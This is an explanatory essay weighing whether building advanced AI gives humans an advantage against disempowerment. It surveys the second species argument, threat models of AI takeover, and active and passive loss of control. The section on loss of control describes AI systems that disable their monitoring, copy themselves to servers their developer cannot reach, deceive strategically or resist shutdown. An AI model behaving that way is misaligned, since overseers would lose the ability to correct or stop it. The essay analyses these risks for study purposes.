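# Does human participation in building advanced AI lower the risk of human disempowerment?

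## What is the claim that building AI gives humans an advantage?

The builder's advantage is the claim that humans face less risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they make it themselves and can shape it beforehand. It is a response to the worry about disempowerment, meaning humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. Disempowerment overlaps with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In theory the two can differ, since a comfortable humanity with no say in its own affairs would count as disempowered, but philosophers could still argue about how much of its prospects it had lost.

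The claim starts from the fact that people build AI. Developers produce today's general-purpose systems by training, which means automatically adjusting a model's internal numbers over many examples or trials until its output scores well. People set up this process and decide what the finished system may do, whereas no other animal played a similar role in the origin of humans.

### Gorillas and the second species

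In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) called the worry the gorilla problem. He writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future except the one humans allow them. He asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. Gorillas came to depend on human decisions without losing a war. Humans clear forest, draw park boundaries and enforce or ignore hunting laws, often for reasons that have little to do with gorillas, and these decisions affect how gorillas live.

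The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, turned this picture into what he calls the second species argument: AI more capable than humans could take the dominant place that humans now hold over other animals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do.) Without a concerted effort to prevent it, Ngo argues, there is a significant chance that all of the following come true:

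1. People build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals conflict with human ones.
4. The development of such AIs leads to their gaining control of humanity's future.

In that case, humanity would become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. The conflict of goals would be a failure of alignment, which is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or humanity intend.

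The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives a shorter version in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, with the single premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 AI Impacts page by Katja Grace and others, gives a version that is easier to check ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities; that if another "species" surpasses humans in those abilities, humans will lose control of the future and most of the future's value will be lost; and that AI will be that species.

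Those three steps leave out who makes the AI, so they would apply equally to an intelligent species that evolved in the sea. The claim that builders have an advantage is an objection based on that omission. The step from intelligence to dominance needs examining first, because if it fails, there is less to object to.

### Does intelligence put a species in charge?

Among animals in general, greater intelligence does not seem to bring dominance over other species. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and other AI researchers go further in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine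 Noema in 2023. They deny that superior intelligence is the key factor when one species wipes out another, and they offer a counterexample. In the Late Devonian, plants diversified quickly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The researchers also reject the idea that species form a hierarchy that AI could top. They describe a web of mutual dependence, in which natural selection often favours cooperation.

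These cases refute any rule that the more intelligent species wins, but the second species argument doesn't depend on such a rule. It depends on the human case, plus some reason to think that whatever set humans apart would set advanced AI further apart. Elephants and moths are compatible with a threshold below which extra intelligence brings little control over other species and above which it brings a great deal. The weakness of this defence is that only one species has crossed the supposed threshold, and one case is weak support for a forecast.

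In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) raises a recent challenge based on survival. He observes that horseshoe crabs have persisted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and that mass extinctions have not tended to spare intelligent species. Klotz grants that humans are ecologically dominant, so his evidence bears on how long an intelligent species lasts and hardly at all on whether it controls other species in the meantime. But he also argues that the danger lies in general intelligence itself, which may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it, and he infers that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this problem. If he is right, the builder's advantage of being able to set an AI's aims beforehand is not enough. His evidence for this part of the argument again comes from a single species, humans,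 which has not gone extinct.

A stronger objection is that humans may dominate mainly because they can communicate and store knowledge in customs, writing and tools, not because of individual brainpower. Carlsmith notes that in many environments a chimpanzee would probably do better than a lone human who had no help and had never been taught anything. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on the work of Joseph Henrich, starts from a related puzzle. Crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes all seem to have converged on similar limits of intelligence, yet humans appear to have gone far past them despite being genetically very close to other primates. If culture explains the difference, a machine that reasons better than any individual person would not necessarily have matched what makes humans powerful, because it would be competing with a whole civilization.

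This is a good reason to distrust the short version of the argument, but it weakens the longer one less, because AI systems might accumulate and share knowledge too. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and recursive improvement among many AGIs to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than humans), and Carlsmith remarks that non-human agents can also form groups and use technology. If the culture objection is right, the dangerous ability would be building up knowledge and institutions without human involvement, and a high score on a test of individual reasoning would be weak evidence of it.

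Richards and colleagues' second argument is that AI depends on people. They say that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or the other's niche, and that none of these applies to current AI. AI could not maintain itself without people, who supply its energy, chips and networks, and a superintelligence would presumably notice this and try to preserve humanity. They concede that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were superfluous if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data-centre construction all came to run without people. But they argue that getting there would be a long process, and that every major step would be a "checkpoint" where humans can intervene.

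The researchers address extinction, and AI's dependence on people protects them better from extinction than from disempowerment. Farmers depend on their cattle and keep them alive, but the cattle have no influence over the farm. The move to a fully automated economy could also be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without seizing power. The checkpoints, however, closely resemble the builder's advantage. "After all, data centers do not build themselves," the researchers write. They reject the comparison with other species, but much of their reassurance rests on humans making and supplying AI. That reassurance depends on how ready people are to recognize a checkpoint and stop at it.

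### "We get to build the stuff"

On the first page of his preface to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) attributes human dominance to a modest advantage in general intelligence that compounded through culture, as each generation built on the achievements of the last. He writes that humanity's fate would depend on the actions of a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. But he adds, "We do have one advantage: we get to build the stuff." In principle, people could build a superintelligence that protects human values, and they would have strong reason to do so.

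Bostrom withdraws much of this reassurance in the same paragraph. He writes that keeping a superintelligence's behaviour under human control, which he calls the control problem, "looks quite difficult" in practice. It also seems to him that humans will get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a short description of the book, words the advantage slightly differently, as "we get to make the first move". This is arguably more exact, because the advantage consists of whatever humans manage to do before the system becomes powerful.

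Other writers who use the species analogy add the same qualification. Russell compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of a superior alien civilization, but adds that AI, unlike aliens, is something "over which we have some say". When Carlsmith brings up aliens, he immediately notes that "we get to build the aliens in question". In his earlier report, he considers this more important than the problem with the mice. Chimpanzees did nothing intentionally to steer the process that produced humans, whereas humans will be able to control many aspects of how they build and empower new intelligent agents. He adds in a note that whether this control will be adequate is "a substantially further question".

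In his conclusion, Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, and next most confident that misaligned superintelligent agents would gain control. He is less sure that their goals would be misaligned by default, and least sure that they would pursue large-scale goals at all. Training can influence both of these last two, so the builder's advantage bears on the premises Ngo trusts least. He also says that whether AI gains control depends on how fast development goes, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them during deployment, and how well people cooperate politically. Humans can influence most of these too. This doesn't refute Ngo, whose argument includes the condition "without a concerted effort to prevent it" from the start. He is pessimistic about goals because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are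 inadequate.

How much building AI helps humans depends a lot on whether they get only "one chance", as Bostrom puts it. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures. Russell points out that makers of self-driving cars can find failures in simulators and over millions of miles with a professional driver ready to take over, but that for superintelligent systems of global reach there are "no simulators and no do-overs". If that is correct, being the builder helps only with what can be done in advance. Carlsmith's argument leaves open the possibility of recovering from a failure. One premise is that misaligned systems seek power in ways that collectively do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and a separate premise is that some of this grows into the permanent disempowerment of more or less everyone. A person can accept the first premise and doubt the second because they expect people to react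 to a trillion-dollar disaster. Someone who expects failures to be survivable should therefore value being the builder much more than someone who expects the first serious failure to be final.

### The sparrows and the owl

Bostrom opens his book with a fable about sparrows who, tired from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them. It could look after the old and the young and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder bird, proposes sending scouts to find an abandoned owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle objects, saying they should first think about how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock leaves to search, but two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They find it as hard as Pastus said, especially with no owl to practise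 on, and fear that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom leaves the ending unknown and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

The sparrows are builders of a sort. No owl was threatening them, and they create the danger by helping to bring one into the flock. Doing so also gives them the chance to tame it.

The fable understates the advantages AI developers have. An owlet comes with instincts no sparrow chose, while developers make the AI itself and could in principle make one that needs no taming. They can also practise on the weaker systems they have already built. But the fable understates the difficulty too, because sparrows have watched adult owls all their lives and nobody has watched a superintelligence. The division of labour seems to carry over best, with nearly the whole flock going after the egg while two or three birds work on control.

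### What taking part can mean

"Humans build AI" can refer to quite different kinds of involvement, and the comfort on offer differs with each.

The broadest claimed advantage is authorship. Humans have authorship of an AI system if it exists because of their decisions and reflects their choices about its training, testing and use. Bostrom's sentence is about this. Authorship comes in degrees, and the lowest degree gives almost no advantage. In Russell's telling, the gorillas' ancestors also "created" the human line, "accidentally, to be sure", but they had no means of steering it. Authorship is therefore useful only if people's choices determine how the system behaves. A developer who trains a model and is then surprised by what it does has more authorship than the gorillas' ancestors but less than Bostrom's ideal.

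Humans can also take part by doing the work themselves, but AI systems are taking over a growing share of AI research. Taken to its limit, this would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. Russell quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an ultraintelligent machine that could design still better machines, and called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Humans would have built the first such system but would no longer work on its successors, and their position would start to look like that of the gorillas' ancestors. The resemblance need not be complete, because people could in principle keep oversight, meaning that they check what AI systems do and have the power to correct or stop them, even after they stop doing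 the work, much as a patient can refuse an operation without being able to perform one.

Participation can also mean the involvement of particular developers. A small number of companies and laboratories, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. When one of them argues that it lowers the risk by taking part, because it is more careful than its competitors, it is comparing its presence in the field with its absence, and humans would build the AI in either case.

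### Safer than what?

The word "safer" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. AI that humans build could be safer than

- an equally capable intelligence that no human made,
- a world in which nobody builds such AI, or
- AI of the same kind from a different developer.

Humans seem to have advantages with an AI they build that they would lack with an alien intelligence. Builders can influence the AI's aims, test its weaker predecessors and, at least for a while, control its power supply. The advantage is not guaranteed, because builders can abuse their position, for instance by designing an AI to serve one group of people against all others, whereas an alien intelligence would arrive without such instructions. Still, a chance to shape the AI is usually better than none. However, nobody is choosing between the two, since no alien intelligence is on its way that building AI would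 prevent from arriving. The comparison corrects an analogy by showing that humans are better placed than gorillas were, but it doesn't settle what anyone should do.

The claim that humans are safer with an AI they build than with an equally capable alien intelligence settles little about whether to build one. Suppose the chance of disempowerment is 50% if an alien intelligence turns up, 10% if humans build an equally capable AI, and 1% over the same period if nobody builds one. The risk from the human-built AI is then four-fifths lower than the risk from the alien intelligence, but ten times higher than the risk of not building. Someone who reasons "we make it, so we are safer, so we should make it" is using the comparison with an alien intelligence to decide between building and not building.

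Carlsmith, for example, accepts that humans steer the process, but in April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His estimates include the possibility that the relevant systems won't be feasible by then, so his estimate for a world that does build them must be higher, whereas this particular risk is zero if nobody builds them.

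Such a world would have other risks, and the better arguments for building start there. Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine; Russell takes him to have been alarmed by the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War. Russell himself thinks that superintelligent AI would help people to avoid physical catastrophes. Arguments of this kind may succeed, but they succeed or fail on what AI would prevent. Human authorship contributes nothing to the other side of the scale, where there is no AI for it to improve. (The thought that replacement by AI would be less bad because AI would be humanity's descendant is different again. It concerns how bad the loss would be and has no bearing on how likely it is.)

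Russell also doubts that not building advanced AI is a realistic option. He estimates the economic value of human-level AI at thousands of trillions of dollars. He does not see how a ban could be enforced, because progress happens largely on whiteboards around the world and work on narrow, innocuous tools keeps producing techniques of general use. Anyone who agrees with him will ask who should build AI, rather than whether to build it. But humans build the AI in every case being compared, so their involvement can't make one case safer than another. Any difference in risk depends on the developers' care, skill and intentions, and on how one developer's entry changes the behaviour of the rest. A cautious company might take the place of a reckless one. It might also just add another competitor, and then the risk could rise even though humans would still have the full advantage of being the builders.

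## Which risks to human control are distinguished, and which does building affect?

Anyone who claims that building AI makes humans safer has to say which risk it reduces. "Loss of control", "takeover" and "disempowerment" can refer to events that differ in how fast power moves, who ends up with it, and whether people can get it back. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some seem to require an AI more intelligent than humans, and others only a sufficiently capable machine. The differences between these events matter because a developer can do a lot about some and hardly anything about others.

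### Extinction and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, for example after an engineered plague. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may survive and even prosper, but humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. An example would be a world where billions of people live comfortably while automated systems set budgets and laws, and no vote or strike can change what those systems do.

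Extinction is harder to argue for. People live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further way to kill all the survivors. Disempowerment doesn't need a disaster at all. Sienicki and Sienicki express this in an equation:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is any of the three permanent outcomes, C is a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if that catastrophe happens. The last term covers permanent outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that P(C) is 4%, Q is one half and the last term is 3%. P(E) is then 5%. A developer who halves the chance of catastrophe lowers P(E) only to 4%, because the last term stays the same. The equation doesn't estimate the real risk, but it shows why work that prevents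 AI disasters may do little to reduce the risk of disempowerment.

"Disempowerment" can also mean something that happens to one person in one conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines single chat transcripts for "situational disempowerment", in which a user comes away with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgments and actions that are not authentically their own. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and an AI assistant pressures them into putting economic needs first. Developers can look for this in their own products, but humanity could suffer a good deal of it and still be able to change course.

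### Sudden or slow, taken or handed over

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive path to catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative path, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin includes sudden loss, but not gradual loss, among the risks that underlie the tests frontier developers typically run on their models. This is understandable, since a developer can test whether a model can break into a computer but can't learn from testing a single model how many banks and ministries will depend on it.

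Risks also differ in whether AI takes power or people give it away. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls these "active" and "passive" loss of control, terms it takes from the International AI Safety Report. Loss of control is active if a system works against oversight, for instance by disabling its monitoring and copying itself to servers its developer can't reach. It is passive if people delegate important decisions, because they trust the system or because their competitors delegate too, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. For example, a bank might let an AI approve loans until nobody on the staff understood its reasons well enough to overrule it.

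Control can be handed over suddenly or taken slowly, though people often assume that handing over is slow and taking is sudden. A government could hand its air defences to an AI in a single night of crisis, and an AI could spend years quietly gathering influence.

Uuk and colleagues assess experimental evidence about power that AI takes. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it but the studies have serious limitations. In particular, none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The rating doesn't mean that the risk is small. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it is well behind current systems. It also leaves out passive loss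 and defines control from the developer's side, as the ability to reliably predict and steer the system. By that definition, nobody has lost control in the bank example as long as the developer can still predict and retrain the model.

Stix and colleagues prefer to focus on the system's surroundings, because they think researchers don't yet understand models' abilities and tendencies well enough. They recommend checking where an AI system operates, limiting the tools it can use, and giving it only the permissions its task requires. These precautions help against both kinds of loss. But a developer can apply them fully only to its own use of the system, and has to rely on its customers to apply them to theirs.

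Humans can also lose control without anyone or anything gaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives the example of many AI systems competing for energy or financial liquidity so quickly that they exhaust the supply before people can intervene. No system in this example needs to want power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, can account for such cases because they define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By their definition, being in control requires

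- the ability to set goals and change them,
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening,
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and
- subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

Their example of humanity in control is the response to ozone depletion. Scientists noticed the ozone layer thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the ban worked. If AI-generated falsehoods had drowned out the measurements, humanity would have lost control of the ozone layer without any machine gaining it. A developer can make its own model more truthful but can't repair everyone's sources of information.

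### Loss by everyone or capture by a few

Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody. When a truck driver steals the load, the delivery company loses control of the delivery, but the driver doesn't. AI could similarly leave a few people with more control than anyone has ever had. Bostrom told UnHerd that existential risks include a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia that you could never overthrow". The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* describes a similar scenario from the philosopher Toby Ord, a "world in chains" whose regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible.

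It isn't clear whether permanent rule by a few people with obedient machines would count as the disempowerment of humanity, since some humans would still be in control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledge that the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. For nearly everyone alive, though, such rule would be as final as a permanent takeover by the machines.

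The builder's advantage can make capture more likely. Uuk and colleagues note that a system which robustly pursues its developer's objectives remains under control. Such a system protects well against a takeover by the AI, but someone who wanted to rule everyone else would also want one. The advantage belongs first to the people who build the system, and the rest of humanity benefits only if they use it well or others can hold them to account.

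A developer could try to build an AI that preserves human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective based on a formal measure of that power, roughly people's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. The AI could pursue this objective without information about people's current goals, which change and are hard to infer. If the method works, it could protect people from an AI that would otherwise reduce their options. However, the developer has to choose to install the objective, and a developer who wanted power over others would choose a different one.

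### Temporary dependence and permanent loss

People depend on much technology without being disempowered by it. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment excludes temporary delegation because people can reverse it. Chin and colleagues describe a reversible case at the payments company Klarna, which replaced much of its customer service with an AI system that reportedly did the work of 700 agents. Service on unusual cases then got much worse, and the company committed to rehiring staff, which was possible because there were still people able to do the job.

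Recovery like this can become harder as people lose skills. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They went on to solve 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for participants who had never had the assistant. This loss need not be permanent, because people can relearn fractions. But a hospital or power grid that has lost its last trained operators may not have time for people to relearn the work. This is why Chin and colleagues advise organizations to introduce AI in small, reversible steps and to keep a fallback.

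It is hard to establish that a loss of control is permanent, even after it has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove permanence, and that anyone who claims it must explain why recovery will remain impossible. Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be permanent. Stix and colleagues report that the European Union's Code of Practice does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear path to regaining control.

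Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three levels. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in extinction. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. This proxy works reasonably well for disasters, but it would miss a permanent loss of human influence if people kept getting richer, and they leave human disempowerment out of their scope. A developer could therefore do well on this scale and still contribute to disempowerment.

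### Could the danger be that humans gain power?

The risks discussed so far involve most or all humans losing power. In 2021 Alex Flint, an independent researcher, argued that people should worry more about humans gaining power quickly and misusing it.

Flint begins with the fact that every powerful system so far has had people as working parts. A court, for example, could not serve a summons if its judges, lawyers and clerks all stayed at home. AI may produce the first systems that influence the future without people inside them. Humans are good at improving things they can tinker with, and they can tinker with every part of such a system, as they never could with human minds. These systems should therefore grow more powerful over years or decades. Whether humans later lost control of them or kept it forever, there would be a period in which humans became much more powerful very quickly.

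Flint expects this to be dangerous because of what happened as humans gained a great deal of power over the past few millennia. He thinks existential risk is much higher now than it was at the start of that period, even without counting AI. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world.

One reader objected that history before 1945 offers no such pattern. The reader argued that most technology lowers existential risk because it gives people more ways to cope with threats like a meteor strike. The reader saw nuclear and biological weapons as the only plausible exceptions, but doubted that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction and did not see that the speed of development had mattered in either case. Flint replied that existential risk comes from dangerous technology combined with a poorly coordinated humanity, and that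 earlier inventions which lead to dangerous ones add to it too. He added that nobody can look back on an existential catastrophe, so we have to judge past risk by how close humanity came to danger and how badly it coordinated. The reader then cited Michael Faraday, whose nineteenth-century discoveries may have contributed to AI hundreds of years ahead of time. Only someone who already believes that AI is an existential risk would say that Faraday's work increased existential risk, so it can't be evidence for that belief.

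The reader seems right about the history, because one or two cases since 1945 don't establish a trend over ten thousand years. But Flint could still be right to worry about coordination, because a divided humanity with far more power could do itself far more damage. If he is, better alignment would not be enough, because an AI that did exactly what its developers intended would add to human power more reliably than one that often failed them. Developers could release new abilities slowly, but they can't make governments cooperate.

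### Risks that build up and risks taken once

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also distinguishes state risks from step risks. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular situation and accumulates while the situation lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. Total risk would jump and then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent later ones. Delay would give people more time to make the step safer but expose them to every other danger for longer.

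A calculation with invented numbers shows how these risks trade off. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity faces a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year. Over 100 years the total risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Now suppose that building superintelligence carries a one-off risk of 5% and, if it goes well, lowers the yearly risk to 0.01%. If people build it immediately, the total risk for the century is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 5.9%. If they instead wait 20 years and use the time to halve the one-off risk to 2.5%, the total is 1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.975 × 0.9999⁸⁰, or about 5.2%.

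In this example, building is safer than never building, and waiting is a little safer still. The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that either is true of the real world. The example illustrates why it is a mistake to compare the 5% step with zero, since the status quo has its own risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a similar point about technology in general. If risky technology already exists, some risk remains even if development stops, and further development can lower the risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety.

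The conclusion changes easily if the assumptions change:

- If the yearly risk without superintelligence is already 0.01%, never building gives about 1% over the century, which is much better than 5.9%.
- If superintelligence doesn't reduce the yearly risk of 0.1%, building now gives about 14%.
- If the step risk is above roughly 8.6%, never building is safer even when success cuts the yearly risk as hoped.
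- If 20 years of waiting bring no safety progress, the total is about 7.6%. Waiting beats building now only if it brings the step risk below about 3.3%.

Builders most directly influence the step risk, which they can reduce by testing systems, improving training and using extra time well. They have no comparable influence over the risk from asteroids or wars while everyone waits, although a successful AI might reduce that risk afterwards.

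Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also denies that there is a risk-free baseline, and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether and when to have dangerous surgery. However, his most striking figure concerns a different question, whether superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it and would have about 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. Launching it at once then increases their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies immediately. This holds for any x below about 97%. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone would therefore raise their life expectancy, but it would be far more dangerous to humanity's survival than the 9.5% in the invented example. Bostrom says that he considers only the interests of existing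 people, and he mentions his earlier work showing that very long delays can be best for someone who also counts future generations.

The two viewpoints could lead developers to different decisions. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. The paper therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such people might launch a safer system earlier.

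Advanced AI probably poses state risks as well as a step risk. Stix and colleagues expect that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, which might still happen after researchers had solved alignment. That would be a state risk, and it would accumulate for as long as people kept such systems running. The slow erosion of human influence doesn't look like a single step either. In the invented example, both would raise the yearly risk after superintelligence arrives and could cancel the benefit of a successful transition.

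Since the categories overlap, one event can belong in several rows of this table.

| Kind of risk | What a builder could do | What lies outside a builder's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Test models for abilities that could help kill large numbers of people, and restrict access to them | Plagues, wars and asteroids that don't involve AI |
| Disempowerment of survivors | Design systems that people can challenge, correct and replace | Whether institutions keep the authority and the will to do so |
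| Sudden takeover by AI | Shape the system's aims, limit its tools and permissions, and monitor it | Systems that other developers train |
| Slow erosion of human influence | Study how customers use the system and warn about growing reliance | The combined effect of many separate decisions to replace people |
| Power that people hand over | Make the system's decisions easier to check, and refuse some high-stakes uses | Competitive pressure on customers to delegate |
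| Control that nobody gains | Test how its systems behave in groups, and limit how fast they act | Interactions with other companies' systems |
| Capture by a few | Train systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developer | Independent checks on the developer |
| Dependence that becomes permanent | Introduce AI in reversible steps | Whether customers keep trained staff and a working fallback |
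| Rapid gains in human power | Release new abilities gradually | Coordination between governments |
| State risks from other causes | Build AI that helps to reduce them | The danger that accumulates before such AI exists |
| Step risk of superintelligence | Use any delay to make the system safer | Whether competitors wait too |

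## How could building an AI let people shape its aims?

The risk of an AI takeover depends partly on the AI's aims, which developers influence at every stage of its creation. They control which systems multiply, they can alter a system from the inside, and they train it on a vast record of human life. Optimists base a separate argument on each of these facts, and together these arguments make the strongest case for the builder's advantage.

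### What developers decide

The models behind today's chatbots start as billions of numbers, called weights, with random values. Developers train a model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, a computer uses a method called gradient descent to calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the predictions, and adjusts the weight in that direction. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and further training adjusts the first model's weights to make answers that the second model scores highly more likely.

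Nobody writes the finished model's aims as lines of code. So far as it has aims, they emerge from training, and people influence the result by choosing

- the training data, including what to leave out,
- the score that training improves, such as human ratings or the share of programming tasks the model completes,
- the tests a model must pass before release,
- which trained versions to develop further and which to delete, and
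- how many copies to run, who may use them, and which tools the copies can reach.

Developers can keep, copy and delete versions of an AI, much as breeders select animals. They can also use gradient descent to change the AI's behavior by adjusting every connection in its network, but no breeder can make a dog gentler by adjusting every connection in its brain.

### AI as a domesticated animal

In an article for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that intelligence alone doesn't imply a wish to dominate, because two equally intelligent beings can have completely different aims, or none at all. People who fear a more intelligent species usually assume that it would have this wish. That is a reasonable assumption about aliens, who would probably have evolved by natural selection, which tends to favour creatures that look after themselves. If Boudry is right, humans should be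 safer with an AI they made than with an evolved alien, provided that natural selection doesn't shape the AI as well.

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI. Under the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition, natural selection doesn't require genes, only individuals that vary, offspring that resemble their parents, and variants that differ in how well they survive and multiply. AI seems to meet these conditions, since there are many models, new ones inherit designs and data from old ones, and customers adopt some and abandon others.

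Hendrycks argues that the pressure comes from companies and armies. A firm whose AI agents must never break the law has fewer options than a rival whose agents must only avoid getting caught, so the rival tends to win and other firms copy its agents. An AI that staff can easily switch off is more likely to disappear than one built into a company's daily operations. AI generations could also be perhaps only minutes long, which would leave people little time to notice a trend. This can happen even if nobody wants a selfish AI. The AI doesn't have to want anything either, because Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the intention.

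Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders stop aggressive animals from reproducing and often kill them. Lewontin's definition covers both blind selection and selection by people with a purpose, but the prediction of selfishness rests on cases of blind selection. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting with this broad definition and drawing a conclusion that requires selection to be blind.

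The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a textbook case, organisms inherit only from their parents, change comes in small steps, and nobody plans it. AI development is less Darwinian. Developers take ideas from their competitors, so a system can inherit from many others, and they can replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, they can predict, though imperfectly, what a change will do before they make it.

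Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion because most choose their own mates, and an animal that escapes and breeds freely has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI is still domesticated, noting that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. People still decide which models to release, no matter how much of the work AI does.

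Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not make AI safe. An army that selected its AI for lethality would have domesticated it in their sense, and the American Bully XL is a domesticated dog that can endanger its owner. Even if people control the selection, as the argument holds, they may not select for safety.

Boudry also points out that breeding has never removed all of the wolf's traits from dogs, and that cattle still fight for their lives after thousands of years on farms. He thinks AI developers should go further and aim for systems with no instinct for self-preservation, which would never resist being switched off. Developers have an advantage over breeders because they don't start with a wild animal. But a language model learns from text by people, who have that instinct and often write about it.

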